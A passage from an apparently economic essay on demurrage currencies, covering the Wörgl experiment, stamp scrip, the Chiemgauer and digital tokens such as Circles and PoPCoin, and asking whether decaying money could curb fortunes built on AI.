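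The lower return takes a long time to cancel the gain. If the founder reinvests every dividend, 10 billion growing at 7% needs about 31 years to overtake 13.3 billion growing at 6%. A nurse who has not yet bought shares gets no windfall, and pays a third more for the same dividends when saving for retirement. Shares in fast-growing companies gain most. If *g* is 5%, the same fall in *r* doubles the price, from 50 to 100 times the dividend. No company grows at 5% for ever, but AI shares would probably rise more than those of a water company.

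In Rehme's model, Gesell's charge lowers the return by roughly one point in the short run, but the fall does not last. If investors required 6% for five years and then 7% again, the share's price would rise by about 4.5% instead of a third. A permanent fall needs much more capital. With Rehme's production function, the capital stock must grow by about 26% to bring the return from 7% to 6%, and all the money in his model economy would pay for an increase of only about 3.5%. The rest would have to come from years of extra saving. Gesell expected this saving once money no longer set a floor under interest, but Rehme's long-run results show no sign of it.

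### Which profits new capital can compete away

Gesell expected competition to remove such windfalls. Tobin (1969) worked out the asset prices that would balance people's portfolios if output stayed fixed. Those prices also affect what firms build, because firms can profit from making assets that sell for more than they cost to make.

A data centre that costs 100 million to build and earns 7 million a year after upkeep and replacement is worth 100 million when investors require a 7% return. If the required return falls to 6%, its value rises to about 117 million. Other firms can still build one for 100 million, so they do, and the price of computing falls until each centre earns 6 million a year and is worth 100 million again. The owners lose the windfall and a seventh of their income, and customers pay less. Gesell's argument is strongest here, and it applies to any part of the AI industry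 that more investment can reproduce.

The table shows how much four assets initially gain in value from the same fall in the required return. The first three earn a level income for as long as they last, while the site's rent grows by 3% a year.

| Asset | How long it earns | Rise in price at first | What ends the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 5 years | 2.7% | Rivals buy more chips |
| Data centre, with upkeep | For ever | 17% | Rivals build more data centres |
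| Patent | 20 years | 8.3% | The patent expires |
| Site with a scarce grid connection | For ever | 33% | Someone builds new power lines |

Chips gain little because they wear out or become outdated before a lower rate can matter much. Companies can also make more of them in principle, although only a few can make the most advanced ones and new factories take years to build. Trained models are harder to classify. A rival with enough money, chips and skill can train its own, and any single model loses value when a better one appears, but a company's ability to keep producing better models might last.

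Consider again the AI company that earns 5 billion a year in ordinary interest and 25 billion in monopoly profit. Suppose the ordinary return falls to 4% and rivals build until their equipment earns no more than that. The owners' income drops from 30 billion to 29 billion. If the monopoly profit lasts forever, its value rises from 500 billion to 625 billion, which raises the value of the whole company from 600 billion to 725 billion. If the monopoly lasts only ten years, the company's value rises from about 293 billion to 303 billion. In both cases the founder earns less but is richer on paper. The charge would reduce the fortune only if cheap loans helped rivals break the monopoly sooner.

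### Inflation as a tax on money

Few economists have modelled demurrage, but many have studied inflation, which enters the portfolio condition in the same place. Economists call inflation a tax on money because the issuer can spend new notes while everyone else's notes lose value. But findings about how inflation affects borrowers do not apply to demurrage, which does not reduce the real value of debts as inflation does.

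Geromichalos and Herrenbrueck (2017) combine two opposing effects of inflation. Inflation makes people hold less money, which makes trade harder and discourages production, a cost Milton Friedman stressed. It also leads people to invest more, because capital is a partial substitute for money. This is the Mundell-Tobin effect. The outcome depends partly on the interest rate on government bonds. If bonds pay well, savers move from money into bonds instead of capital, and investment falls.

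Friedman concluded that prices should fall just fast enough to make holding money costless. Altermatt and Wipf (2022), in *Liquidity, the Mundell–Tobin Effect, and the Friedman Rule*, find that inflation above this rate is optimal if and only if it raises investment. When it does, a small increase above Friedman's rate brings a gain proportional to the increase, while the loss from hampered trade grows with the square of the increase and is negligible at first. This argument supports a mild charge on holding money but gives little support for a heavy one.

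These results concern the total, not its distribution. In Menner's model, the members of each household share everything, which removes the differences in cash that random trade would create. He notes that tracking those differences takes cumbersome simulations. In models that keep the differences, equal payments of new money can help people who have run short of cash at the expense of people who hold a lot. The effect on inequality therefore depends on who holds money and what the issuer does with the proceeds.

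In a hypothetical village, nine worker households each spend 30,000 a year and keep 3,000 in money. One owner household spends 300,000, keeps 10,000 in money and has 5 million in shares. Inflation or decay of 5% costs each worker household 150, or 0.5% of its spending, and the owner 500, or 0.17%, so the burden is three times as heavy for the workers. If the issuer divides the total of 1,850 equally, every household receives 185, so each worker household gains 35 and the owner loses 315. But if the charge also raises share prices by 1%, the owner's shares gain 50,000 in value.

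A charge on everything people own has a much stronger effect. *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which a flat tax on total wealth quickly stabilises the distribution. Even a 1% rate does about as much as a strong income tax, because income is a tiny share of a large fortune and becomes a smaller share as inequality grows. Demurrage would work this way if money were the only thing people could own. Fujii's proposal instead uses decaying money for consumption and ordinary money for saving, so it would leave large fortunes alone by design.

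## The Wörgl experiment of 1932–33

Economists' models give conflicting answers about decaying money, and its advocates usually point to the real case of Wörgl, a railway junction in the Austrian Tyrol with about 4,200 inhabitants at the time. The town council paid wages in decaying notes, which circulated from the end of July 1932 until September 1933. In those months the town repaired its streets and reduced unemployment while the rest of Austria sank further into the Depression. It is hard to tell how much the decay contributed to these improvements, because the town changed several things at once and many of its accounts have disappeared.

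### A town that could not pay its debts

*Der Welt ein Zeichen geben* (Ottacher, 2007), a history of the scheme, describes how Wörgl lost most of its large employers. The cellulose factory employed about 400 workers in 1930 and four watchmen in 1933. Railway jobs fell from 310 to 190. The council owed 1.3 million schillings to a savings bank in Innsbruck, mostly for a school, roads and water pipes. In 1931 the interest rate rose from 7% to 10%, which brought the annual interest to 130,000 schillings, and the town fell behind on its payments. Residents also owed the town more, as unpaid municipal taxes grew from 26,000 schillings in 1927 to 118,000 in 1931. Between 350 and 400 residents were out of work, and about 200 of them no longer received state benefits and depended on the town for support.

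Michael Unterguggenberger became mayor in 1931, when the council's two equal blocs drew lots for the post. He was a railwayman and Social Democrat who had studied Gesell's ideas since 1917, and he blamed the slump mainly on money that circulated too slowly. The council asked the province and then the finance ministry for a cheap loan of two million schillings, but got only an emergency credit of 12,000. The mayor then talked to councillors, merchants and workers one by one, and recruited the parish priest and the local leader of the Heimwehr, a right-wing militia, as trustees. Four shopkeepers promised to take the new notes, and the others followed because they feared losing the town's employees as customers. The council approved the plan unanimously on 8 July 1932.

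### How the certificates worked

The town called its notes labour certificates, and a committee ordered 32,000 schillings' worth in values of 1, 5 and 10 schillings. The monthly stamp cost 1% of the face value, or ten groschen on a ten-schilling note. Anyone who passed on a note with stamps missing received its face value minus the cost of those stamps.

The council had to buy the certificates from the trustees with an equal amount of ordinary schillings, which the trustees deposited at the local Raiffeisen bank, a cooperative. Holders could change certificates into schillings at the bank or the town hall for a 2% fee. The trustees had meant to set aside 32,000 schillings, but 12,000 proved enough because so few certificates were in use at any time. The bank lent this money to wholesalers at 6% and passed the interest to the relief fund. Ottacher points out that the scheme did add money to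 the local economy, contrary to the mayor's claim, because the certificates and the schillings behind them circulated at the same time.

The town paid out the first certificates, worth 1,800 schillings, as wages on 31 July 1932. Town employees received half of their pay in certificates, and later three-quarters, while workers on the relief projects received all of their pay in certificates. Residents could use them to pay rent, municipal taxes, and water and sewage charges, but not provincial or federal taxes. The railway and the post office refused them.

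Suppose the town deposits 1,800 schillings to obtain certificates and pays its workers with them. The workers buy food, the grocer uses the certificates to settle his old taxes, and the town pays the next wages with the same certificates. It has now paid 3,600 schillings in wages, half from its original deposit and half from the grocer's taxes. The certificates helped because people paid their taxes sooner, though they gave the town almost no income directly.

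Ottacher puts the average amount in circulation at 5,490 schillings and says it passed through the town treasury about 36 times a year. Fisher's *Stamp Scrip* (1933) repeats the mayor's claim that the first wages came back to the town twenty times a month, nearly seven times Ottacher's rate. The town never had to issue more than about 12,600 schillings. Souvenir hunters took perhaps a third of these, so no more than about 8,000 were in use at once.

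### The reported results

September (2026), in *A sustainable miracle?*, gathers the figures that usually appear in accounts of Wörgl. Tax revenue rose by 34.4% and municipal investment by 219.7%. Unemployment fell by 25%, while in Austria as a whole it rose by 19%. Prices did not noticeably rise. The town rebuilt and asphalted roads, extended its drains, put up street lamps, and built a concrete bridge and a ski jump. A Swiss politician questioned thirteen residents, from the priest to the cinema owner, and found all of them in favour of the scheme, with the only complaint being that the stamps did not stick well enough.

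The figure of a 25% fall in unemployment comes from Fritz Schwarz, a Swiss campaigner for free money. Ottacher reports that Thomas Wendel later found Schwarz had left out the layoffs in Wörgl during 1933. Including them, unemployment fell by 11% to 16%. The national comparison is doubtful too, because Ottacher's own totals for Austria rise by only about 7%, from 557,000 unemployed in 1932 to 598,000 in 1933.

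Even the smaller fall, roughly 40 to 60 people, was an achievement in those years. The relief projects employed 20 men at first, 45 after six weeks and 60 after twelve, so the town's own hiring could account for the whole fall.

The figures for unpaid taxes are even less certain. Mayor Unterguggenberger's final report, *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment*, states that residents owed 83,000 schillings and paid 77,327 of it during 1932. Other accounts put the debt at 118,000 and the payments at about 79,000. But the certificates circulated only in the last five months of 1932, and Fisher reports payments of 4,542 schillings in the first month. At that pace the town would have collected only about 23,000 by the end of the year. Either payments sped up a great deal, or residents paid much of the money before the first certificate appeared. Alex von Muralt, who wrote one of the main contemporary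 accounts, thought only an impartial accountant could confirm the mayor's figure.

One statistic has changed meaning as it was repeated. September cites 53.8% as the fall in unpaid taxes, while Ottacher gives the same figure as the rise in payments of old taxes over the previous year.

Ernst Bundsmann, a professor at Innsbruck, called the experiment "all bluff" because the town's total income fell slightly, from 319,731 schillings in 1931 to 315,356 in 1932. The mayor pointed out that Wörgl's share of federal and provincial taxes had dropped by nearly 29,000 schillings, and that the 1931 figure included a one-off payment of 76,425. Excluding the tax share and the one-off payment, the town's income rose from about 151,000 schillings to 252,000. This supports the claim that the town had much more money to spend, but it doesn't show that the decaying notes caused the increase.

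Fisher cites the local Raiffeisen bank as further evidence. Withdrawals had exceeded deposits for a year until August 1932, when deposits exceeded withdrawals by 6,591 schillings. But the outflow had already shrunk from 44,362 schillings in August 1931 to 12,355 in July 1932. The town's own payments into the backing account, which came to 9,006 schillings in the first two months, may explain much of the remaining improvement.

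### The certificates that went back to the bank

Fisher expected few people to exchange their certificates for schillings, because a monthly stamp cost 1% and redemption cost 2%. That reasoning holds for someone who would spend the note within a month or so. Anyone who wanted to save for longer did better to pay 2% once than 1% every month, and people also needed schillings for train tickets, postage and shopping outside the area.

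September found signs that holders redeemed a great many certificates. Von Muralt reported that they exchanged 34,500 schillings' worth in the first nine months, nearly three times the 12,000 schillings in the backing account. Alfred Hornung and W. Broer reported income of 1,326 schillings from the 2% redemption fee, which implies redemptions of 66,300 schillings. Broer also quotes a town secretary who recalled that he and his colleagues took their pay straight downstairs to the bank and exchanged it.

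The table compares the three reports with the average of 5,490 schillings in circulation.

| Account | Redeemed (schillings) | Period | Per month | Share of average circulation per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Muralt | 34,500 | Nine months to March 1933 | 3,830 | 70% |
| Hornung | 66,300 | Whole scheme | 4,910 | 89% |
| Broer | 66,300 | Five months to December 1932 | 13,260 | 242% |

The higher sum may be too high. Hornung's entry for the 1,326 schillings, which Ottacher reproduces, covers sales of notes to collectors as well as exchange fees. If collectors supplied part of the money, holders redeemed fewer certificates than calculated.

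The town may have kept its promise even though redemptions exceeded the backing, because the bank and the town could reissue redeemed certificates, and the town would then have to deposit fresh schillings. Over nine months, 34,500 schillings could therefore pass through an account that never held more than 12,000. September considers this possibility but cannot check it, because the surviving deposit figures cover only the first two months. The Second World War destroyed many of the town's accounts, and the institute in Wörgl that keeps the archive told him that the daily exchange records had not survived the 1960s. September does not read German and could not visit the archive, so papers that bear indirectly on the question may still exist.

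If the town did keep refilling the account, the certificates were safe, but a good part of the wages turned back into ordinary money within weeks. September thinks this could have become expensive, because 34,500 schillings was 62% of the town's 1931 revenue, which he puts at 55,111. The mayor and Bundsmann both used a far higher total of 319,731, and the redemptions look much less threatening against that figure.

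Mises Daily's *A Free Money Miracle?* goes further and predicts that the scheme would soon have ended in a bank run. Once people had paid their old taxes, they would have had no reason to hold a note that lost value when they could exchange it for one that did not. That reasoning is convincing, but the prediction of a run is less so, because it assumes that people would have redeemed 7,000 schillings' worth of certificates every day until the backing was gone. The 7,000 figure is an estimate of daily trade, in which at most 8,000 schillings' worth of certificates changed hands repeatedly. If everyone had redeemed their certificates at once, 12,000 schillings would have covered them, provided that the bank could call in its loans to the wholesalers. More likely, the scheme would have ended quietly, with the certificates going back to the bank and staying there.

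### Unpaid taxes, public works and publicity

Hornung wrote a doctoral thesis on Wörgl at Innsbruck in 1934 and became the experiment's best-known critic. He argued that unpaid taxes were crucial to keeping the certificates in circulation, and perhaps the only thing that did. Anyone who owed the town money could hand over a certificate at full value. The certificates' loss of value gave them a reason to do so before the next stamp fell due, but only because they had a large debt to pay. According to von Muralt, residents made 90% of their back-tax payments in certificates. September reckons that at this rate they would have cleared the debt by the second year, and the town would have needed another way to keep people interested in the certificates.

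Hornung's monthly figures are some evidence against his view. An average of 5,725 schillings was in circulation in December 1932 and 5,825 the following August, although by the mayor's account residents had paid nearly all their overdue taxes by the end of 1932. New taxes kept falling due, and some people paid theirs in advance to avoid buying stamps. The overdue taxes explain the scheme's quick start and much of the money for the first public works better than they explain the notes' later circulation.

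Accepting the notes for taxes might have worked even if they had not lost value. In the same years, some American towns issued notes that residents could use to pay taxes and that paid interest instead of losing value. September cites a study by Loren Gatch, which found that these notes did better than local notes that could not be used for taxes.

The public works are another explanation. The town spent about 100,000 schillings on them in 1932, and only some of this depended on the certificates. A federal unemployment fund paid 3.50 schillings per worker per day. If the relief gangs grew as Ottacher describes and worked six days a week until the end of the year, the fund paid about 20,000 schillings in total. With the province's 12,000, outside help would have paid for about a third of the works. Mises Daily adds that the Innsbruck bank cut the town's overdue interest by 50,000 schillings,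 and concludes that Wörgl was an ordinary case of Keynesian spending.

This slightly understates the certificates' role. The town had to contribute its own money to qualify for federal aid, and the decay probably helped it collect that money. Ottacher reports that when the scheme ended, the town dismissed 40 relief workers in October 1933 and another 40 in November. Within a few months it stopped the extra works. (It had supposedly employed only 60, another sign that the figures are imprecise.) The layoffs fit the mayor's warning that without the notes the town would lose both tax income and outside aid, but they would also fit if the backlog of taxes had simply run out.

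Wendel estimated that the certificates let local businesses sell at least 270,000 schillings' worth of extra goods, and that each certificate contributed almost nine times as much to output as an ordinary schilling. The estimate depends on how many of these purchases would have happened anyway. Someone who bought bread with a certificate might have saved the schilling they would otherwise have spent on it. Schillings could therefore have circulated more slowly while the certificates circulated quickly, but nobody recorded the schillings' circulation.

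Publicity also brought money into the town. Economists and journalists came to see the experiment, and some stayed for weeks. Collectors bought notes as souvenirs, and the town profited because nobody would redeem them. But most of the visitors came in 1933, after unemployment had begun to improve, so publicity cannot explain the improvement in the first months. Ottacher also thinks that the shared effort gave people confidence, which the town's accounts would not show.

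### What one town can show

Wörgl shows that ordinary people will accept notes that lose value over time at face value if they can pay their taxes with them. It also shows that a council can issue and withdraw such notes without visible inflation, at least when they amount to little more than one schilling per resident, compared with about 159 schillings in national money. It is well documented that the notes returned quickly to the treasury.

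The Wörgl experiment cannot show what demurrage contributed. That would require comparison with a similar town that had the same public works and tax rules but certificates that kept their value. Neighbouring Kirchbichl, with about 3,000 inhabitants, cannot serve as that comparison because it joined the scheme in January 1933 and its notes circulated in both places. No one collected data during the experiment that would allow a comparison afterwards.

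Even less is known about the scheme's effect on wealth. The mayor and council wanted to create jobs and get people spending, and they left no figures on who owned houses, land or savings before and after. The charge was too small to change much. According to Hornung's accounts, stamps brought in 679 schillings over the whole scheme, about 16 groschen per resident. The money went to poor relief.

Hornung called the charge a disguised tax that was unjust because it ignored people's incomes. Ottacher replies that most people avoided it by paying their municipal taxes before the stamp fell due, which would explain why it raised so little. But a charge of 1% a month on an average of 5,490 schillings would raise only about 740 over thirteen and a half months, which suggests that holders paid for most of the stamps due and that the income was low because few notes were in circulation. Nobody recorded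 who paid, though relief workers received only certificates and had the least choice.

A wealthy resident could ignore the scheme. Participation was voluntary, ordinary schillings remained available, and savers could exchange the notes for schillings at a loss of no more than 2%. The Innsbruck savings bank, the town's largest creditor, took no part and accepted only schillings. Interest rates in Wörgl did not fall as Gesell had hoped, which Ottacher attributes to the small area in which the notes circulated. The experiment therefore did not test the part of Gesell's theory that matters most for large fortunes.

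### The ban

The Austrian National Bank objected before any certificates were in use. Its Innsbruck branch learned of the plan from a newspaper on 21 July 1932, and the next day the finance ministry telegraphed the governor of Tyrol to stop it. The district governor in Kufstein sided with the town. He argued that the certificates were not money, because nobody had to accept them, and recommended waiting for the results. The federal chancellery repeated the order, but the town ignored it.

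On 5 January 1933 the district authority banned the certificates. It relied on Article 122 of the National Bank's statute, which gave the bank the sole right to issue notes payable to the bearer that could serve as money. The fine for breaking this rule was ten times the amount issued, with a minimum of 10,000 schillings. The governor of Tyrol rejected the town's appeal in February, and in March the council decided to take the case to the Administrative Court in Vienna. Its lawyer thought the case was unlikely to succeed but not quite hopeless.

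Meanwhile the certificates stayed in use, now illegally. In June the mayor spoke in Vienna to 170 other mayors, many of whom wanted to copy him, and the National Bank pressed the government to act without waiting for the court. The chancellery argued that such notes might do little harm in a single case but could have very unpleasant effects if the practice spread, and it warned of inflation. In July the authorities gave the town until 10 August to call in the notes, and the mayor asked for an extension to the end of the month.

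The mayor dates the withdrawal to 1 September 1933. According to Ottacher, the last certificates left circulation by 15 September, after officials had threatened to send the police. The court dismissed the complaint on 18 November, with journalists from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and the United States attending. The judges considered only whether the ban had a basis in law, not whether the certificates had revived the local economy or repaired the town's finances.

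## Other decaying currencies, from stamp scrip to digital tokens

The mayor of Wörgl had closely followed a similar experiment at a Bavarian coal mine before he proposed his certificates. North American towns and one Canadian province tried decaying money in the same decade, a Bavarian district has used it since 2003, and programmers have since written it into software. These schemes all differ from one another in more than one respect, but together they give some idea of which features kept a currency going.

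### The Wära and the coal mine

Two followers of Gesell, Hans Timm and Helmut Rödiger, founded an exchange association in Erfurt in October 1929. It sold notes called Wära at one Reichsmark each and kept the marks in case it had to buy the notes back. Each month, holders had to add a stamp costing 1% of the face value, as holders in Wörgl later did. The association spent the stamp revenue on promoting Gesell's ideas. By 1931 more than a thousand businesses had joined.

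The best-known user was Max Hebecker, the owner of a closed coal mine at Schwanenkirchen, a village of about 500 people. In an admiring article quoted by Fisher, Hans Cohrssen wrote that Hebecker borrowed 40,000 Reichsmarks in 1931, reopened the mine and paid his workers in Wära. The village shops took the notes because their customers had no other money. The shops passed them to wholesalers, who passed them to manufacturers, some of whom spent them on Hebecker's coal. In other accounts, the loan was 50,000, most of it in Wära, and miners received a third of their pay in marks. Hebecker employed 45 people at first and later 60. He also opened a shop stocked by member firms and gave a 5% discount on coal to anyone who paid in Wära.

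Cohrssen claimed that the same loan in ordinary marks would have failed because people would have hoarded them. This is doubtful, since miners who had been out of work for two years needed food and owed money to the shops. A loan that put 60 people to work in so small a village would have helped in any currency, and the regional banks had refused to make one. The coal probably mattered more than the stamps, because someone who could always exchange a note for coal at a discount had little need to worry about whether the next shop would take it.

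Fisher reports that no more than 20,000 Wära circulated at any one time, although people said that 2.5 million Germans had handled them in 1930 and 1931. If the average note was worth one Wära, each would have had to pass through the hands of 125 different people on average, or more than one new person every week for two years, which seems too many.

The Reichsbank investigated, and Hebecker faced charges of issuing banknotes illegally, but the court in Deggendorf found no offence. The finance ministry then banned the Wära in the autumn of 1931 under an emergency law, and Hebecker had to dismiss most of his miners.

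### American stamps that taxed spending

Stamp scrip reached the United States in 1932, when the small town of Hawarden, Iowa, issued some. Bruce Champ (2008), in *Stamp Scrip: Money People Paid to Use*, explains that Hawarden made an important change to Gesell's design by leaving dates off its notes. Instead, a buyer had to attach a new stamp at each purchase, usually in front of the seller, and both of them signed it.

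Requiring a stamp at each purchase, rather than each week, reversed the incentive to spend scrip quickly. Suppose a one-dollar note needs 52 two-cent stamps, as in Fisher's plan. If the stamps fall due weekly, someone who keeps the note for a month pays eight cents, while people who pass it on four times a week pay an average of half a cent per purchase. If they fall due at each purchase, every buyer pays two cents and keeping the note costs nothing. The stamp is then a 2% sales tax, and workers who recognised this refused to take their pay in scrip. A note that nobody spends also never fills up with stamps, so its last holder cannot redeem it.

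Most American schemes nevertheless copied Hawarden. Joel Harper, who surveyed hundreds of communities for a 1948 doctoral thesis, found 95 issues of stamp scrip by 37 cities, eight counties and many business groups. Only two used dated stamps. Most issues were worth between $300 and $500, and none above $2,000 succeeded. The largest municipal issue, $120,688 in Polk County, Iowa, failed.

There are few figures on how quickly the scrip circulated. Evanston, Illinois, reported that its scrip changed hands four times a week over a short period, and Russell, Kansas, and Rock Rapids, Iowa, reported about twice a week. In Mason City, Iowa, which combined dated and undated stamps, notes changed hands barely more than once a week. Champ thinks ordinary money circulated much more slowly at the time, but the scrip was for shopping, while ordinary money included people's savings.

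Champ blames the failures on the inconvenience of the notes, which people no longer tolerated once ordinary money was available again. Many merchants also hesitated to accept scrip, and workers would not take it unless merchants did. Cities did better with scrip that needed no stamps. This is evidence against charging people for spending, but it is weak evidence about demurrage because so few of the schemes charged people for holding money.

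### Alberta and the Swiss WIR

The Canadian province of Alberta tried the dated design on a larger scale. In August 1936 its Social Credit government, led by William Aberhart, began paying road workers partly in one-dollar "prosperity certificates". Holders had to add a one-cent stamp every week for two years, after which the province would redeem the certificate. The stamps cost 52% of face value a year, more than four times the rate in Wörgl. Many merchants refused the certificates. The province soon offered to redeem them monthly, holders returned most of them, and the scheme ended in 1937. Aberhart's government had the legal power to keep it going, but people preferred Canadian dollars.

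Swiss followers of Gesell founded the WIR in 1934 as a circle of businesses that buy from one another on credit. A member borrows WIR francs, usually against collateral, spends them at other member firms and repays the loan by selling to members. The WIR charged demurrage at first but dropped it in 1948. *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency* (Zhang, Basescu and Ford, 2020) describes the WIR as a commercial barter network that still exists.

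The WIR probably lasted because borrowers always need WIR francs to repay their loans. Unpaid taxes created a similar demand for the Wörgl certificates, but new loans keep renewing the demand for WIR francs.

### The Chiemgauer

Christian Gelleri, a teacher in the Bavarian town of Prien am Chiemsee, started the Chiemgauer with six students to raise money for a school sports hall. It began circulating in 2003 and is now one of the longest-running currencies with demurrage. One Chiemgauer costs one euro. Until 2015 the demurrage charge was 2% a quarter, or 8% a year. It is now 6% a year and starts after the first 90 days. Holders of paper notes pay 3% every six months, while the electronic version, which accounts for most of the turnover, loses about 0.016% a day.

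Businesses, unlike consumers, can change Chiemgauer back into euros, but they receive only 95 euros for 100 Chiemgauer. Of the five euros they lose, two cover administration and three go to a charity chosen by the customer who first bought the Chiemgauer. Customers thus support a local cause at no cost to themselves, and businesses have a reason to look for suppliers who accept the currency. Of the businesses, 54% exchange none of their Chiemgauer.

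| Year | Users | Businesses | Chiemgauer in circulation | Yearly turnover | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,735 | 540 | 119,000 | 1.27 million | 6.4 |
| 2010 | 3,049 | 602 | 495,000 | 5.00 million | 5.1 |
| 2015 | 3,922 | 561 | 787,000 | 7.61 million | 4.3 |
| January 2022 | 3,766 | 416 | 1,077,000 | not published | not published |

Turnover was still about 7 million in 2025. Gelleri says growth has stalled, partly because firms must pay taxes in euros and German law requires them to pay wages in euros too.

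In 2015 the Chiemgauer circulated 2.9 times as fast as the euro. Supporters attribute this to demurrage, but people keep their savings in euros and buy Chiemgauer to shop, so it would circulate faster even without a charge. Its velocity also fell by a third between 2006 and 2015, although the charge stayed at 8%. At the 2015 pace, when the average Chiemgauer changed hands about every 85 days, a typical holder would pay nothing under the present rules.

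The exchange fee is a stronger influence. A business with idle electronic Chiemgauer loses 5% if it exchanges them now. If it waits, it loses nothing for 90 days and then 6% a year, so it takes about 13 months to lose as much. In Wörgl the two costs were equal after only two months, which may explain why holders there redeemed so many certificates while the Chiemgauer mostly stays in use.

### What kept a currency alive

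| Currency | Charge | Backing | Who accepted it | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wära | 1% a month | Reichsmarks | Member firms, Hebecker's mine | 1929–31 | Government ban |
| US undated scrip | Often about 2% per purchase | Sales of stamps | Some local shops | 1932–34, often for months | Awkward to use, dollars returned |
| Alberta certificates | 1 cent a week per dollar | Stamps and the province's promise | Some merchants | 1936–37 | Holders redeemed them |
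| WIR | Dropped in 1948 | Members' debts | Member firms | Since 1934 | Still in use |
| Chiemgauer | 8% a year, now 6% | Euros | About 400 to 600 firms | Since 2003 | Still in use |

Where governments did not intervene, the rate of decay does not explain which currencies lasted. The WIR continued for decades after it dropped demurrage, while Alberta's certificates, which carried a steep charge, failed. The surviving currencies have a group of businesses that wanted to take part, and leaving is hard, either because members owe debts in the currency or because exchanging it is expensive.

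Being accepted for taxes supported the notes in Wörgl and some American towns. The Chiemgauer shows that a currency can survive without this if it has enough loyal users, though perhaps only on a small scale. In 2022, its total money supply was about 290 euros per user.

Demurrage might still have made people spend somewhat sooner, but, as in Wörgl, there was no matching currency without the charge to compare against. There is also no evidence from any of these currencies that the charge made wealth more equal. Their users held small sums for shopping and kept the rest of their wealth in other forms.

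### Decay by software

Stamps were a nuisance, and a digital currency does not need them. Freicoin, a variant of Bitcoin launched in 2012, charges holders about 5% of their balance a year and gives the money to miners, whose computers maintain the currency's public ledger. It never came into wide use, and its design would not make holdings more equal, because miners with the most equipment collect most of the charge.

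Circles, which Martin Köppelmann conceived in 2014, gives everyone new money in a unit called the CRC. The paper *Circles*, by Köppelmann, Boes and Ernst, sets out the main rules: anyone can open an account, each account can create one CRC an hour, and every balance loses 7% a year. Only people may create CRC, but companies and AI agents can use it through a separate type of account.

Updating every account each night would be expensive, because each change to a blockchain's records costs a fee. Circles explains in its guide for developers that the software stores only the balance and the day on which it last changed. When someone looks at the account or makes a payment, the software works out what remains:

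current balance = stored balance × 0.93^(days since last change / 365.25).

An account that held 1,000 CRC when it last changed 200 days ago now holds about 961. If its owner then receives 50, the software stores a balance of 1,011 with today's date. The missing 39 CRC no longer exist, and nobody collects them. Unlike the holder of a paper note, the owner cannot put off the charge or forget to pay it.

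PoPCoin, which Zhang and colleagues designed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, follows similar rules with a slower decay of 2% to 5% a year. It grew out of Ford's *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2018), which argues that the successes and mistakes of earlier generations should not dominate the opportunities of later ones. Zhang and colleagues also considered coins that vanish after a fixed life of *L* years. In a steady economy, a fraction 1/*L* of these coins would disappear each year, so a constant annual decay of 1/*L* removes money at the same average rate. They preferred constant decay because a coin close to expiry would be worth less than a new one, so people would have to check the age of every coin they accepted.

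### Why balances drift towards the same level

Suppose everyone receives *u* units a year and balances decay by a fraction *d* a year. Next year's balance is

*H*′ = (1 − *d*) × *H* + *u*.

The balance stops changing when the decay equals the new issue, *d* × *H* = *u*, which gives

*H* = *u* / *d*.

Each year, a person's balance moves toward *u*/*d*, whether it starts above or below, and the gap shrinks by the fraction *d*.

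Circles issues one unit an hour, or 8,766 a year, so at 7% annual decay, issuance and decay balance at about 125,000 units (8,766 / 0.07). Köppelmann and colleagues give 120,804 because their software applies the decay daily, so new units begin to shrink within the year. PoPCoin's illustrative figures of 2,922 units a year and 2% decay give 146,100.

The table compares two people who only create CRC and never buy or sell anything. One starts with nothing and the other with a million.

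| Years | Newcomer | Starts with a million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 10 | 62,300 | 546,300 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 92,500 | 326,700 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 114,200 | 169,000 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 120,400 | 123,500 | 1.03 |

Closing half the gap takes about nine and a half years. Köppelmann and colleagues chose 7% partly so that a person would come close to the full level over an 80-year life, and partly because the supply of US dollars has grown slightly less than 7% a year since the 1960s.

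If a person's sales exceed their purchases by *s* units every year, their balance tends towards (*u* + *s*) / *d*. A shopkeeper who takes in 87,660 CRC a year more than she spends would end up with about eleven times the balance of someone who breaks even. The decay therefore shrinks old fortunes, but it does not prevent large balances among people who keep earning more than they spend. This matters for AI because its owners may keep receiving very large incomes.

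Zhang and colleagues prove that PoPCoin puts an upper limit on monetary inequality, but the limit is loose. In the worst case, one person collects all the money except the latest issue. If the system issues 2% of the supply each year, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from zero to one) would then be about 0.98 just after the payment. Actual inequality would probably be much lower, because reaching the limit would require one person to keep collecting everything that everyone else received.

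The equal issue is also smaller than it may sound. Köppelmann and colleagues estimate the share of a user's spending that it would cover as

(0.07 + *g*) / (*V* × (1 + *g*)),

where *g* is the yearly growth in the number of users and *V* is velocity. With 2% growth and a velocity of one, this is about 9%, compared with the 25% to 30% or more that they expect of a basic income. If Circles changed hands as often as the Chiemgauer did in 2015, the share would be only about 2%. Demurrage is meant to raise velocity, so the better it does this, the less of people's spending the equal issue covers.

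All of this depends on each person having only one account. Circles keeps every user's CRC separate and relies on trust between users to make them interchangeable. If Alice trusts Bob, anyone holding CRC that Bob created can exchange them for CRC that Alice holds. Alice therefore has a reason not to trust a stranger with ten accounts, who could exchange worthless CRC for the CRC she holds. PoPCoin would instead check people in person at gatherings.

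### Wealth outside the currency

The formula applies only to balances held in the currency. A person with a million CRC can buy land, gold or shares, and the seller then bears the decay. CRC balances gradually become more equal, but the buyer is as wealthy as before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design taxes money but not property or investments, which may make other assets more attractive. They expect the currency to appeal mainly to people with social or political motives.

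An AI company that accepted Circles could sell them for euros every evening. It would pay about 0.02% in demurrage on any Circles it held overnight, and nothing on its chips, data centres or shares. Even if the whole euro area used Circles as its only money, the equalising effect would apply only to that money, worth roughly 44,000 euros per person, and would not change who owns companies.

Köppelmann and colleagues think that issuing money equally to everyone could still slow the growth of large fortunes, since people who have little would get more of the benefit of creating money. Banks could no longer create money by lending and would have to compete for deposits. This could reduce banks' profits, but most of an AI owner's wealth does not come from creating money.

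### Circles in use

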